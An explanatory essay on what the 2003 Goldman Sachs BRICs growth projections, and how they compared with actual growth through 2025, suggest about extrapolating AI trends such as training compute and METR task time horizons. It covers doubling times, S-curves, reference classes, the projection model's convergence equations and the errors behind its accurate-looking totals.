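# What long-range growth projections for countries teach about extrapolating AI trends

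## Growth rates, projections and the AI trends compared with them

A long-range growth projection estimates how large a country's economy will be several decades ahead, given assumptions about its workforce, its investment and how fast it adopts new technology. The best known are in *Dreaming With BRICs* (Wilson and Purushothaman, 2003), a paper from the investment bank Goldman Sachs that projected the economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China to 2050. Enough time has passed to compare much of that projection with what happened.

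People who follow artificial intelligence also extrapolate trends, but over shorter periods and at much higher growth rates. They plot some measure of AI progress on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps upward multiply the quantity by equal factors (1, 10, 100 and so on). Growth at a constant percentage rate then makes a straight line, which is easy to extend. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the intuition behind this as a belief that AI progress is remarkably regular as well as rapid. He thinks most people are suspicious at first and are persuaded only after the line has predicted better than their own guesses.

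Economists have been projecting growth for longer than AI forecasters have, and some of them decided against extending past trends in a straight line. How much their record can teach someone who extrapolates AI trends depends on how similar the two kinds of growth are, and so on exactly what each group measures.

### Measuring a national economy

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Final goods and services are those bought by the end user, so bread counts, but the flour inside it isn't counted a second time. GDP also excludes unpaid work. *Measuring GDP*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the example of a baker who adds to GDP by selling a loaf but not by baking the same loaf for his family. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, so it rises only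 when a country produces more. Dividing it by the population gives GDP per head, which is closer to what people mean when they call a country rich. A country can have a very large economy while its people are still fairly poor, as Wilson and Purushothaman expected of China and India in 2050.

To compare countries' GDP, economists convert it to a common currency, normally the US dollar, using one of two rates. The market exchange rate is the rate at which currencies actually trade, while the purchasing power parity (PPP) rate is the one at which the same goods would cost the same in both places. *Purchasing Power Parity* (Callen, 2018) gives the example of a hamburger that sells for £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a PPP rate of two dollars to the pound, regardless of the market rate. For rich countries the two methods give similar results. For most emerging and developing economies,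 GDP is two to four times larger at the PPP rate, because haircuts and other services that can't be shipped abroad are cheap there.

Market rates suit financial flows but are volatile. PPP rates are steadier and reflect living standards better, but they rest on occasional price surveys (the 2003–06 round covered about 1,000 products in some 147 countries), and statisticians have to estimate them between surveys. The choice of rate can determine whether a projection looks accurate. If a country doubles its real output while its currency gains 50% in real value against the dollar, its economy triples at market rates. Wilson and Purushothaman projected in dollars and expected rising currencies to supply about a third of the four countries' gains, so a country could match the growth rates they projected and still miss their dollar figure by a wide margin.

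### Doubling times and compounding errors

If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its starting size. Its doubling time is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

which comes to about nine years at 8% growth. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives the usual shortcut, the "rule of 72": divide 72 by the percentage rate. He adds that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000. The rule of 72 is accurate enough for countries and useless for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, or 400%. The rule would give a doubling time of about two months, and the formula gives 5.2.

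If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 5% a year and the other at 6%, after 20 years they will have grown 2.65-fold and 3.21-fold, so the faster one will be about 21% larger. After 50 years it will be 61% larger. Reasonable economists can disagree about a country's growth rate by well over a percentage point, and a difference of one point is hard to notice in any single year.

With AI trends the same kind of disagreement goes much further. If a quantity doubles every 7 months, two years bring it to about 11 times its starting level. If it doubles every 4 months, two years make six doublings, a factor of 64. In general, the ratio between two paths with doubling times T₁ and T₂ after a time t is

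2^(t/T₁ − t/T₂)

and because time sits in the exponent, the error multiplies by the same factor in every period. The 61% gap that two economies needed 50 years to open appears between these two AI paths in a little over six months.

The figures of 4 and 7 months are close to published estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) fitted a trend to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record, which it rounds to seven months, and 131 days for models released since 2023. The 131-day estimate has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over two years, doubling every 107 days gives about 113-fold growth, while doubling every 161 days gives about 23-fold, even though both figures come from the same dataset and method.

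The same error looks much smaller if one asks when a trend will reach some level instead of how high it will be on some date. The economy growing at 5% needs about 24 years to reach the size that the other reaches in 20, so a 21% error in size is a four-year error in timing. The AI path that doubles every 7 months takes 42 months to grow 64-fold, and the faster path takes 24. A forecaster who picked the wrong one is off by a factor of six on the level after two years and by a year and a half on the date of 64-fold growth. Which error matters more depends on the decision, since somebody planning a power station cares about the level and somebody drafting a law probably cares more about the date.

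### Extrapolation, projection and forecast

Extrapolation means carrying a past growth rate forward unchanged. Wilson and Purushothaman wrote that "simple extrapolation gives silly answers over long timeframes". For example, if China had kept growing at 8% a year, its rate at the time, its economy would have been three times the size of the American one by 2030 and 25 times by 2050. In their model, which let growth slow as China caught up with richer countries, China passed the United States only around 2040.

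That model produced a projection, which is a path that follows from stated assumptions, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. *Population projections*, from the French research institute IPP, describes the logic of a projection as "if such trends continue, then such a population will result". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (dated September 2021) lists the assumptions behind its ten-year figures for the US labour market, including full employment, no new major wars and no pandemics. It presents the result as a plausible scenario for studying long-term trends and deliberately leaves out business cycles.

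Official bodies don't quite agree on how to distinguish projections from forecasts. *Forecasts and projections*, from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, uses "projection" for past trends rolled forward, perhaps with some assumptions about how the future relates to the past, and "forecast" for work that also allows for planned or possible policy changes. By that definition, a projection is close to an extrapolation. The Goldman Sachs model would fit neither definition well, because it assumed sensible policies and also didn't simply continue past trends. Wilson and Purushothaman themselves used "projections", "forecasts" and "predictions" within a few pages.

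Strictly, a projection is wrong only if its assumptions held but the projected path did not come true, and its makers can nearly always find an assumption that failed. Wilson and Purushothaman warned of "a good chance" that bad policy or bad luck would keep their projections from coming true. But they also offered the projections to investors as a benchmark for setting expectations, and investors who used them that way needed the path to be about right, whether or not the assumptions held. It seems fair to judge projections both on whether the path came true and on whether a careful reader should have doubted the assumptions that failed.

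### Curves that flatten

The usual objection to straight lines on logarithmic charts is that exponential growth always ends. An S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, starts as an exponential and flattens toward a ceiling. An epidemic is the standard case, and it is the one that the blog Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* starts from: cases multiply while most people are still healthy and stop multiplying when the infection runs out of people. The simplest formula is

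y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate, and m the moment when the curve reaches half its ceiling.

Long before the midpoint m, the formula reduces to an exponential, K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt). The ceiling K and the midpoint enter it only as the product K·e^(−rm), so early data cannot separate them. A curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint 3.3 doubling times later has almost the same early part. When the lower curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, the two differ by less than 1%. At 10% of the ceiling they differ by about a tenth, which is still far less than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI capability. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues more generally that early observations can be used to estimate the growth rate but give almost no information about the ceiling or the turning point. Fitting software does not help much. According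 to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, it tends to make the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows.

One reason METR gives for not fitting S-curves to its own data is that, with only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a sound reason to distrust a predicted plateau, but a plateau could still be near, because the same data can't rule one out. Knowledge of the ceiling has to come from outside the data, from understanding what drives the growth. For example, epidemiologists know roughly how many people can catch a disease, and economists who study poor countries can use the income level of rich ones as a rough guide to where catching up stops.

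### Four AI series

Most arguments about AI trends draw on a handful of measured quantities, and four of them recur in what follows.

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI counts them in floating-point operations, or FLOP.
- Chips sold means the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* expresses computing power as an equivalent number of H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia.
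- A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it is predicted to complete with a given success rate, usually 50%.
- Combined benchmark scores here means the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI merges results from 41 standard tests into one number.

Training compute and chips sold are inputs. Among the AI trends, they are the closest to economic statistics because both are based on counting physical things. Unlike a GDP series, which follows one country through good decades and bad, the training-compute trend follows the largest models at each point in time, whoever built them.

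The time horizon is easier to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures how hard a task is, and that the AI system usually finishes several times faster than the human. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the public chart ended in May 2026.

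The Epoch Capabilities Index has no doubling time, and a percentage increase in it means nothing, because its scale is arbitrary, fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Steady progress is a straight line on an ordinary axis, currently rising about 14 points a year. Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year is equivalent to a doubling every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's 131 days. The two measures mostly score the same companies' models, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

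### Countries as a reference class

Using national growth to judge AI trends treats countries as a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes help to judge a new one. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes the method for construction projects. The forecaster collects comparable past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. In practice, the forecaster moves the best guess toward the class average and widens the range around it.

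Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked in a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in the field, was then able to recall how similar teams had fared from the same stage. By his recollection, about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

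Flyvbjerg says a reference class should be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the case at hand. Meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other. Countries are a broad enough class, with many economies and decades of data, including many that grew exceptionally fast for a while, but whether they are comparable with AI is open to challenge. Flyvbjerg concedes that apt classes are harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that reference class forecasting can miss unprecedented outcomes, which some people expect from AI. Kahneman, in remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), deferred to Flyvbjerg on how to choose a class. He guessed that Flyvbjerg would recommend picking more than one and thinking harder if their statistics disagree. The statistics may well disagree for AI. Astral Codex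 Ten points to air speed records, which stalled once the last generation of engines reached its limit, and to solar power, where forecasters kept predicting a levelling-off that did not come.

If fast national growth usually fades after some number of years, it is also unclear whether to measure the equivalent period for AI in years or in doublings. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is a little over 13 doublings. An economy growing at 8% a year would take about 120 years to grow that much. The AI trend is younger than many national booms were when they ended, but it has already gone through far more doublings than any of them.

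## How the 2003 BRICs projections were built

Wilson and Purushothaman split growth into the workforce, the capital stock and technology, made an assumption about each, and added up the results year by year to 2050, rather than fitting a trend to past GDP. Economists had been making projections like this since at least the early 1970s, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *World Order in 2050*, and in 1997 the World Bank had already picked out China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Russia as a "Big Five". Goldman Sachs dropped Indonesia and called the other four the BRICs. It compared them, in dollars, with six rich economies it called the G6: the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy.

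The equations fill about a page of an appendix, and a reader can reproduce much of the result from them with a calculator. Most of the result depends on one assumption about how quickly poor countries catch up.

### Labour, capital and technology

The starting point is the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard tool of growth economics:

Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

Y is real GDP, K is the capital stock (machines, buildings, roads) and L is labour. A is the level of total factor productivity, or TFP, which covers whatever lets the same workers and machines produce more. The exponent of one third is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, a conventional figure. In growth rates the formula becomes approximately

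GDP growth = TFP growth + 1/3 × capital growth + 2/3 × labour growth

so a country that adds 3% to its capital stock and changes nothing else grows by about 1%.

For labour, Wilson and Purushothaman used the US Census Bureau's projections of the population aged 15 to 60 and assumed that the share of those people who work would stay roughly stable. Labour looks like the safest input, since everyone who would reach 15 before 2018 had already been born, but Goldman Sachs later dropped the assumption of a stable share. In *The Path to 2075*, a later set of the bank's projections, Daly and Gedminas (2022) found that when the working-age share of a population fell by one percentage point, the employed share typically fell by only a quarter of a point, largely because people retired later.

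Each year in the model, 4% of the capital stock wears out and new investment adds to it. The assumed investment rates were constant at 19% of GDP for Brazil, 22% for India and 25% for Russia, while China's fell from 36% to 30% during the 2010s. The model has no separate term for education, so any gain from better schooling is counted as growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The calculation ignores booms and recessions. It starts in 2005, and the bank's ordinary forecasts cover the years before.

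The G6 projections are simpler. Output per worker grows 2% a year in all six countries, so the differences in their growth come from demographics.

### Catching up as an equation

Convergence is the tendency of poorer economies to grow faster than rich ones, because they have less capital per worker and can adopt technology that already exists elsewhere. The first reason is already in the capital rule. Wilson and Purushothaman put the second into the equation for TFP:

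TFP growth = 1.3% − 1.5% × ln(country's income per head / US income per head)

For a country poorer than the United States, the logarithm is negative, so the second term adds to TFP growth. It adds about 3.5 percentage points a year for a country at a tenth of the American income, one point at half the American income, and nothing at parity. The 1.3% is the assumed long-run rate for the United States. Once capital grows in step with output, TFP growth of 1.3% produces growth of about 2% in output per worker, the same figure as for the G6.

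So American income does the job of the ceiling in an S-curve, except that this ceiling keeps rising.

The 1.5%, called the convergence speed, is harder to justify. Wilson and Purushothaman described it as within the range of academic estimates. But Daly and Gedminas later studied 122 economies and found no convergence in the 1980s and 1990s once they left out China and India. If anything, richer countries grew slightly faster. As a group, emerging economies began to grow consistently faster than rich ones only in the mid-1990s. In 2003, the assumption fitted Japan and South Korea well and most poor countries badly. Economists usually answer that convergence is conditional, meaning that poor countries catch up if their policies and institutions allow it.

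Wilson and Purushothaman made some allowance for this. They gave Brazil and India a slower convergence speed for the first twenty years, citing weaker education and infrastructure, and raised it from 2020 until all four countries shared the same speed. They did not print the slower figure, but *The N-11* (Wilson and Stupnytska, 2007), an update that added eleven countries, includes a full table. The table has Brazil and India converging at 0.8% and China and Russia at 2.0% until 2020, with all four reaching 1.5% by 2035. Wilson and Stupnytska argued that the high speed for China and Russia reflected the easy gains available to formerly planned economies. They also conceded that without that speed they could not match the growth those countries were already achieving.

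The method therefore relies partly on extrapolation. Its equations contain no past growth rate, but the people who chose the convergence speeds knew the past rates and picked speeds that produced growth close to them. Projected growth starts near the recent rate, then slows as the income gap narrows.

### From real growth to dollars

In the projections, a country's real exchange rate against the dollar rises each year by the amount its labour productivity growth exceeds the American rate of 2%. If Chinese output per worker grows 6% in a year, the currency gains 4%. The reasoning is that poor countries' currencies trade well below their PPP rates and move toward them as productivity rises.

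Under this rule, every extra point of productivity growth raises dollar GDP twice, once through real growth and once through currency appreciation. China's projected real growth averages 4.8% over the fifty years, which multiplies the economy about tenfold. Its currency appreciates by 289%, to nearly four times its starting value. Together these take Chinese GDP from $1.1 trillion in 2000 to $44.5 trillion in 2050, a 41-fold rise.

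### One year for China

The first simulated year shows how the parts fit together. It also reveals that the appendix does not specify whether "income per head" in the TFP equation is measured at market exchange rates or at PPP.

For 2005, the published tables give China real growth of 7.9% and a 12.8% rise in dollar GDP, so the currency must have gained about 4.5% against the dollar. By the exchange-rate rule, that means output per worker grew about 6.5%, which leaves about 1.3% for growth in the workforce. Labour contributes two thirds of that 1.3%, or 0.9 points of GDP growth, so capital and TFP must account for the other 7.0 points.

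At market rates, Chinese income per head in 2005 was $1,324 against $39,552 in the United States, a ratio of 3.3%. The logarithm of that ratio is −3.4, so the equation gives TFP growth of 6.4%. That leaves only 0.6 percentage points of GDP growth for capital to contribute, which means the capital stock can be growing by just under 2% a year. If China invests 36% of its GDP, its capital stock would grow that slowly only if it were already worth about six years of output. That is not credible, because an economy that invests 36% and grows at 8% settles at a stock worth three years of output (36 divided by the sum of 8% growth and 4% depreciation).

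Using PPP incomes removes the problem. A 2001 Goldman Sachs paper, quoted in Tooze's *BRICs twenty years on* (2021), put China's economy slightly above Italy's at market rates, and about four times as large at PPP as at market rates. Multiplying Chinese income by four, as a rough correction, brings it to 13% of the American level. TFP growth is then 4.3%, capital contributes 2.7 points, and the implied capital stock is worth three years of output, as it should be. A factor of three gives 3.3 years, which is also reasonable.

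The 2007 update supports the same conclusion. With its convergence speed of 2.0%, market incomes would give China TFP growth of 7.5% in 2006, almost all of the 7.7% a year that Wilson and Stupnytska projected for GDP over the following decade. Both papers therefore probably used PPP incomes, though this is an inference from the published numbers, and a different starting capital stock or an unpublished adjustment could change the arithmetic somewhat.

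### Growth that fades by design

The same method gives a rough breakdown for 2050, the last year of the projection. If Chinese PPP income follows the published real growth rates, it reaches about 42% of the American level by then. The GDP figures below come from Wilson and Purushothaman, and the contributions are reconstructed.

| China, percentage points a year | TFP | Capital | Labour | GDP growth |
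|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2050 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 2.7 |

China's projected growth slows by more than five percentage points, and three changes contribute almost equally. Technology improves more slowly because there is less left to copy, capital grows more slowly because the investment rate falls and depreciation takes a larger share of investment, and the workforce shrinks. Only the first is convergence in technology. A forecaster with only the census tables would still have expected China to slow.

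The assumed slowdown in growth leaves China's economy 1.26 times the size of the American one in 2050, instead of the 25 times that constant 8% growth would give.

The projections for the other countries are far from straight-line extrapolations. India's growth dips from 6.2% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2020, then climbs back to 6.2% in the mid-2030s, because its convergence speed rises while its income is still far behind. For Brazil, the equations projected a recovery, with growth starting at 4.2%, although the country had averaged 2.9% over the previous decade and the bank expected 1.1% for 2003. Wilson and Purushothaman warned that their assumptions for Brazil might still be too optimistic without deeper reform.

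### Which assumptions matter

They also changed the inputs one at a time. Cutting China's convergence speed by a third lowers its average growth over the fifty years from 4.8% to 4.3% and its dollar GDP in 2050 by 39%. Losing half a point of growth a year for fifty years makes the economy only about 21% smaller than it would have been. The rest of the drop comes from the exchange-rate rule, under which slower productivity growth also weakens the currency by about the same proportion. Together, the two effects multiply GDP by 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.62.

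The paper's best-known result is that China's economy overtakes that of the United States. If one parameter is lowered from 1.5% to 1.0%, China's projected 2050 GDP falls by 39% to about $27 trillion, below the $35 trillion projected for the United States.

Raising India's convergence speed to that of China and Russia lifts its average growth through 2030 from 5.8% to 7.4%, making its economy over 50% larger by then, before any currency effect. Investment matters much less. Taking five percentage points off China's investment rate lowers its average growth through 2030 only from 5.7% to 5.5%, and the same cut in all four countries lowers their 2050 GDP by about 13% on average. This greater sensitivity to convergence speed is awkward because statisticians measure investment every year, while convergence speed has to be estimated from past growth.

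Wilson and Purushothaman compared their results with Ross Levine and David Renelt's statistical model, which explains a country's average growth by its initial income, investment, population growth and schooling. The two models' thirty-year growth rates were within half a percentage point of each other for all four countries (5.6% against 5.8% for China, 3.7% against 3.3% for Brazil). This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both models assume that poor countries catch up. A comparison with history gave better evidence that the projections were not extreme. Japan's economy grew nearly eightfold between 1955 and 1985 and South Korea's nearly ninefold between 1970 and 2000, whereas the projection has China's growing a little over fivefold in its first thirty years.

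### The test on 1960 to 2000

In the most informative check, a back-test, Wilson and Purushothaman applied the same method to eleven countries as they stood in 1960 and compared projected average growth over the next forty years with actual growth. They had no population projections from 1960, so they used the actual population figures, in effect assuming perfect foresight about the workforce.

The errors were small for the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy. Those countries had grown steadily, and all of them started much richer than India or Korea, so the catch-up term added less to their projected growth. The other six countries were more like the BRICs. Growth fell short of the projection in Argentina and in India and Brazil, the only two BRICs in the sample. The projection was too low for the Asian economies that grew unusually fast, in some cases by a lot.

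Wilson and Purushothaman called the results generally encouraging and concluded that the method was broadly sensible. That is fair for the average of the eleven countries, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but generous for single countries. Comparing average growth rates also makes the errors look small, since an error of one percentage point a year leaves the size of an economy wrong by nearly half after forty years. O'Neill, Wilson and colleagues (2005) described the results even more positively in *How Solid are the BRICs?*, saying the method would have been accurate for the developed countries and for some key Asian economies, with India an exception.

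Countries with policies that held growth back did worse than projected, and countries where things went unusually well did better. Wilson and Purushothaman took this as support for the condition they attached to their projections. But they judged those policies in 2003, when they already knew which countries had grown.

### What the condition excuses

The projections depend on the four governments keeping policies, and building institutions, that support growth. This mainly means low inflation and sound public finances, stable political institutions, openness to trade and foreign investment, and education. None of these appears in the equations. They affect growth through the investment rate and the convergence speed, so the values assumed for both will turn out too high for a badly governed country.

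Such a condition is useful only if we can check it without looking at growth itself. To make that possible, O'Neill and colleagues at Goldman Sachs introduced a Growth Environment Score, the simple average of 13 measures such as inflation, schooling, corruption and telephone lines, on a scale from 0 to 10. One extra point was associated with about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth. Two years later, Wilson and Stupnytska used the score to set convergence speeds. It implied 1.0% for China and 0.9% for Russia, but they used 2.0% for both.

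Daly and Gedminas abandoned the score after finding that it had explained past differences between countries fairly well but had predicted future productivity growth poorly. They replaced it with each country's recent productivity performance relative to what its income would suggest, an advantage or handicap that halves every five years. After nearly two decades, the bank's best evidence that a country had the right conditions for growth was therefore its recent growth. In 2003, the condition would have been of very little help in deciding which of the four projections to trust.

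This makes it hard to count a shortfall against the projections. If Brazil grew slowly, its policies had presumably not been good enough, and Wilson and Purushothaman had said in advance that Brazil faced the most immediate obstacles. O'Neill and colleagues described the projections as what could happen if everything went right, which a country should not be able to beat, yet all four countries grew faster than projected in 2004. The original description was more modest, "reasonably successful development" without miracles, which allows for faster growth. How surprising a miss in either direction should be therefore depends on which description one uses.

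The projections can be wrong for reasons unrelated to how well the four countries are governed. A currency can fail to follow productivity, the workforce can shrink faster or slower than projected in the census tables, and the G6 can miss the 2% growth rate assumed for all of them. The equations also leave out the oil price, and Wilson and Stupnytska warned that a large fall in it would put Russia on a lower path in dollars. If a country keeps its policies sound but its growth slows much earlier or later than its income gap implies, the convergence equation is wrong.

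The condition also matters more for some claims than for others. The headline result, that the BRICs together would overtake the G6 in 2039, depends mainly on China and India, which pass the G6 on their own in 2043 in the published tables. Even if Brazil and Russia had stopped growing altogether, the date would have moved by at most four years.

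## How the BRICs projections turned out

In 2025 the combined GDP of Brazil, Russia, India and China, at market exchange rates, was about 57% of the G6's. Wilson and Purushothaman had projected 53%, which is close for a calculation made 22 years earlier. The components of the projection were much less accurate than the total. China grew far faster than projected, Brazil and Russia grew far slower after 2010, and most of the currencies gained much less than in the model. These errors happened to offset each other in 2025, but not in 2010 or 2015.

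### Real growth by country

Real growth is the easiest part of the projections to check because it needs no exchange rate. Each cell in the table gives projected growth, then actual growth, in percent a year. The five-year averages include both end years, as the 2003 paper's do, so 2015 and 2020 each count in two periods. Actual growth for 2000–09 comes from Daly and Gedminas, and later figures come from the IMF, including its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) for the years from 2018.

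| | 2000–09 | 2010–15 | 2015–20 | 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.7 / 10.3 | 5.9 / 8.4 | 5.0 / 6.0 | 4.6 / 4.9 |
| India | 5.7 / 6.9 | 5.9 / about 7 | 5.7 / 4.6 | 5.7 / 5.6 |
| Brazil | 3.3 / 3.4 | 4.1 / 2.2 | 3.8 / −1.0 | 3.7 / 2.2 |
| Russia | 5.5 / 5.5 | 3.8 / 2.2 | 3.4 / 0.4 | 3.4 / 2.0 |

The first column flatters the projections a little, because Wilson and Purushothaman already had data or estimates for 2000 to 2003.

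China grew faster than projected in every period. In 2009, with much of the world in recession, it grew 9.2% against a projected 6.9%. Its growth did slow, as the convergence equation implied, but from a much higher rate, and in 2025 it was still 5.0% against a projected 4.2%.

India also grew faster than projected until the pandemic. Its average for 2015–20 is low almost entirely because the economy shrank by 5.8% in 2020. Without that year the average is 6.7%, a full percentage point above the projection. In the 2003 tables, India's growth rate passes China's in 2013. It actually did so in 2015, and India has grown faster than China in every year since 2021. In *BRICS caught up with Goldman Sachs growth forecast a decade early*, the Indian journalist T.N. Ninan rates this as one of the paper's more accurate forecasts.

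Brazil and Russia matched their projected growth in the 2000s and then fell far below it. Between 2010 and 2025 Brazil's economy grew by about 22%, compared with a projected increase of about 76%. Jim O'Neill, the Goldman Sachs economist who coined the acronym, said in The Business Standard's *How Goldman's BRICs flew then faded in two decades* that he got China "very right", and also Brazil and Russia in the first decade, but that their second decade was "close to a disaster".

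He is a bit generous about China. In the 2010s China grew 2.2 percentage points a year faster than the 2003 projection, and Brazil grew 2.6 points slower. These forecasting errors are nearly the same size, but China's looks like a success because it was in the same direction as the paper's headline claim.

### The same economies in dollars

The projected GDP figures are in 2003 dollars, so the simplest way to compare them with today's is to divide each economy by that of the United States in the same year. A country's share of American GDP can change for two reasons:

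change in share = real growth relative to the US × change in the real exchange rate

The real exchange rate is the market rate adjusted for the difference in inflation. If Brazilian prices rise 10% more than American ones and the currency loses 10% against the dollar, Brazil's GDP in dollars is roughly unchanged. Wilson and Purushothaman could therefore leave inflation out by assuming that exchange rates would offset it.

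The table splits the 2025 error in the same way. A factor of 1 means no error, and the product of the two factors is the actual share divided by the projected share.

| | Projected share of US GDP | Actual share | Factor from real growth | Factor from prices and currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 56% | 64% | 1.67 | 0.69 |
| India | 17% | 13% | 1.29 | 0.57 |
| Russia | 12% | 8% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
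| Brazil | 9% | 8% | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| All four | 95% | 92% | | |

The factors are approximate, and the last column also picks up later revisions to the national accounts.

On real growth alone, China's GDP as a share of American GDP would have been about two thirds larger than projected. It was only about 15% larger because the model required the yuan to more than double in real terms between 2003 and 2025, and the yuan gained less than half the required amount. India's real growth was also better than projected, but its share of American GDP was a quarter smaller than projected. The model had the rupee gaining about 77% in real terms by 2025, but its real value barely changed.

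Brazil is unusual because its currency greatly overshot the projected level before ending up close to it. In 2010 Brazil's GDP was 15% of US GDP, against a projected 5%. Its real growth had almost exactly matched the projection, so nearly all of the excess came from prices and the currency. *The BRICs Remain in the Fast Lane* (Wilson, Burgi and Carlson, 2011) puts Brazil's real appreciation over 2009 and 2010 at nearly 50%, partly from higher inflation and partly from a rise in the currency. In India and Russia, real appreciation was smaller and came from inflation, while their currencies fell against the dollar.

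Brazil's GDP passed Italy's in 2010, fifteen years ahead of the 2003 paper's projection. Wilson and colleagues thought the recent advances of the BRICs "should have staying power", but in 2025 Brazil's GDP was below Italy's again.

In 2025, China's GDP as a share of American GDP was 8 percentage points higher than projected. India's was 5 points lower than projected, Russia's 4 and Brazil's 2. The four errors add up to 18 or 19 points in absolute terms, but to about 2 when the positive and negative errors offset each other.

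The G6 projections also contained an offsetting error. The paper's largest miss was Japan's GDP, which Wilson and Purushothaman projected would be 30% of American GDP in 2025. It was 14%. Very little of the gap came from real growth, which averaged 1.2% a year in the 2010s, exactly as projected. Instead, the yen fell and Japanese prices barely rose, whereas the model held the G6's real exchange rates roughly constant. If Japan had reached its projected share, the BRICs' combined GDP would have been about 52% of the G6's instead of 57%.

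The accuracy of the projected total also depends on the year one checks it. The BRICs were projected to reach 22% of the G6's economic size in 2010, 31% in 2015, 41% in 2020 and 53% in 2025. They actually reached 37%, 50%, 56% and 57%. As Ninan points out, they reached half the size of the G6 a decade early and then nearly stopped gaining. The projection for 2030 is 68%, which would require a gain of 11 points in five years, after a gain of less than one point in the previous five. The projections were much too low for 2015 and about right for 2025, and they will probably be too high for 2030.

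The same goes for single countries. Ninan calls India the country closest to its forecast, because in 2023 its GDP was 8.4% of the G6's, against a projected 8.5%. Two years later its share was 7.8%, against a projected 9.7%, even though its economy grew by more than 7% in both years.

### Goldman Sachs's own revisions

During the first decade, the bank's economists mostly worried that they had been too cautious. According to Brazil Global's *BRIC predictions score board* (2011), the BRICs' combined GDP in 2008 was already about 75% above the path projected in 2003, and O'Neill's only regret was that "we weren't bolder". In *A Decade of Better BRICs* (December 2011), O'Neill wrote that the four countries had grown even more strongly than he had envisaged.

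That month the bank published new projections that extended the method to 70 economies and raised expected growth for all four BRICs in the decade that had just begun. The table compares projected average growth for 2010–19 in the 2003 paper and the 2011 update with actual growth. The 2011 projections and the actual figures are from Daly and Gedminas.

| Growth 2010–19, % a year | 2003 projection | 2011 projection | Actual |
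|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| India | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Brazil | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Russia | 3.6 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

The 2011 update almost eliminated the errors for China and India but made those for Brazil and Russia much worse. The average absolute error across the four countries was about 1.8 percentage points a year for both the 2003 and 2011 projections, even though the later ones used eight more years of data and were made after the decade had begun. The economists had adjusted every country's projection toward its recent growth, which improved the projections for China and India but not for Brazil and Russia.

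Daly and Gedminas found that growth across the 2011 set of countries fell short of the projections by a PPP-weighted average of 0.6 percentage points a year. They describe the United States and China as matching the projections and India as slightly exceeding them. They also list Indonesia among the countries that did better than projected, but their table shows it growing 5.4% against a projected 6.0%. Latin America did worst, with Mexico growing 2.7% instead of 5.0% and Argentina 1.4% instead of 4.8%.

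They looked for a pattern in the projection errors and found hardly any. Rich countries did no better or worse than poor ones. Countries whose export prices fell relative to their import prices tended to do worse, but commodity prices are so hard to predict that this was little help in making new projections.

In that next round, published in December 2022, they cut almost every forecast. Expected annual growth for the 2020s fell from 5.4% to 4.2% for China, from 6.0% to 5.0% for India, from 4.7% to 1.9% for Brazil and from 4.0% to 0.3% for Russia. So far the new forecasts look too low. Over 2020–25, growth averaged 4.9% in China, 5.6% in India, 2.2% in Brazil and 2.0% in Russia. The United States, which they expected to grow 1.7% a year over the decade, has averaged 2.4%. Four years of the decade remain and China is still slowing, but on the IMF's current forecasts all five countries' average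 growth for the decade would be above the 2022 forecasts.

The 2011 projections, made after a very good decade for emerging economies, were too high, while the 2022 projections, made after a disappointing one, have so far been too low. Two revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and Russia's projection for the 2020s was made in the first year of its full-scale war in Ukraine, when most forecasters expected worse than what followed. Still, these are the errors one would expect if recent growth persists less than forecasters assume.

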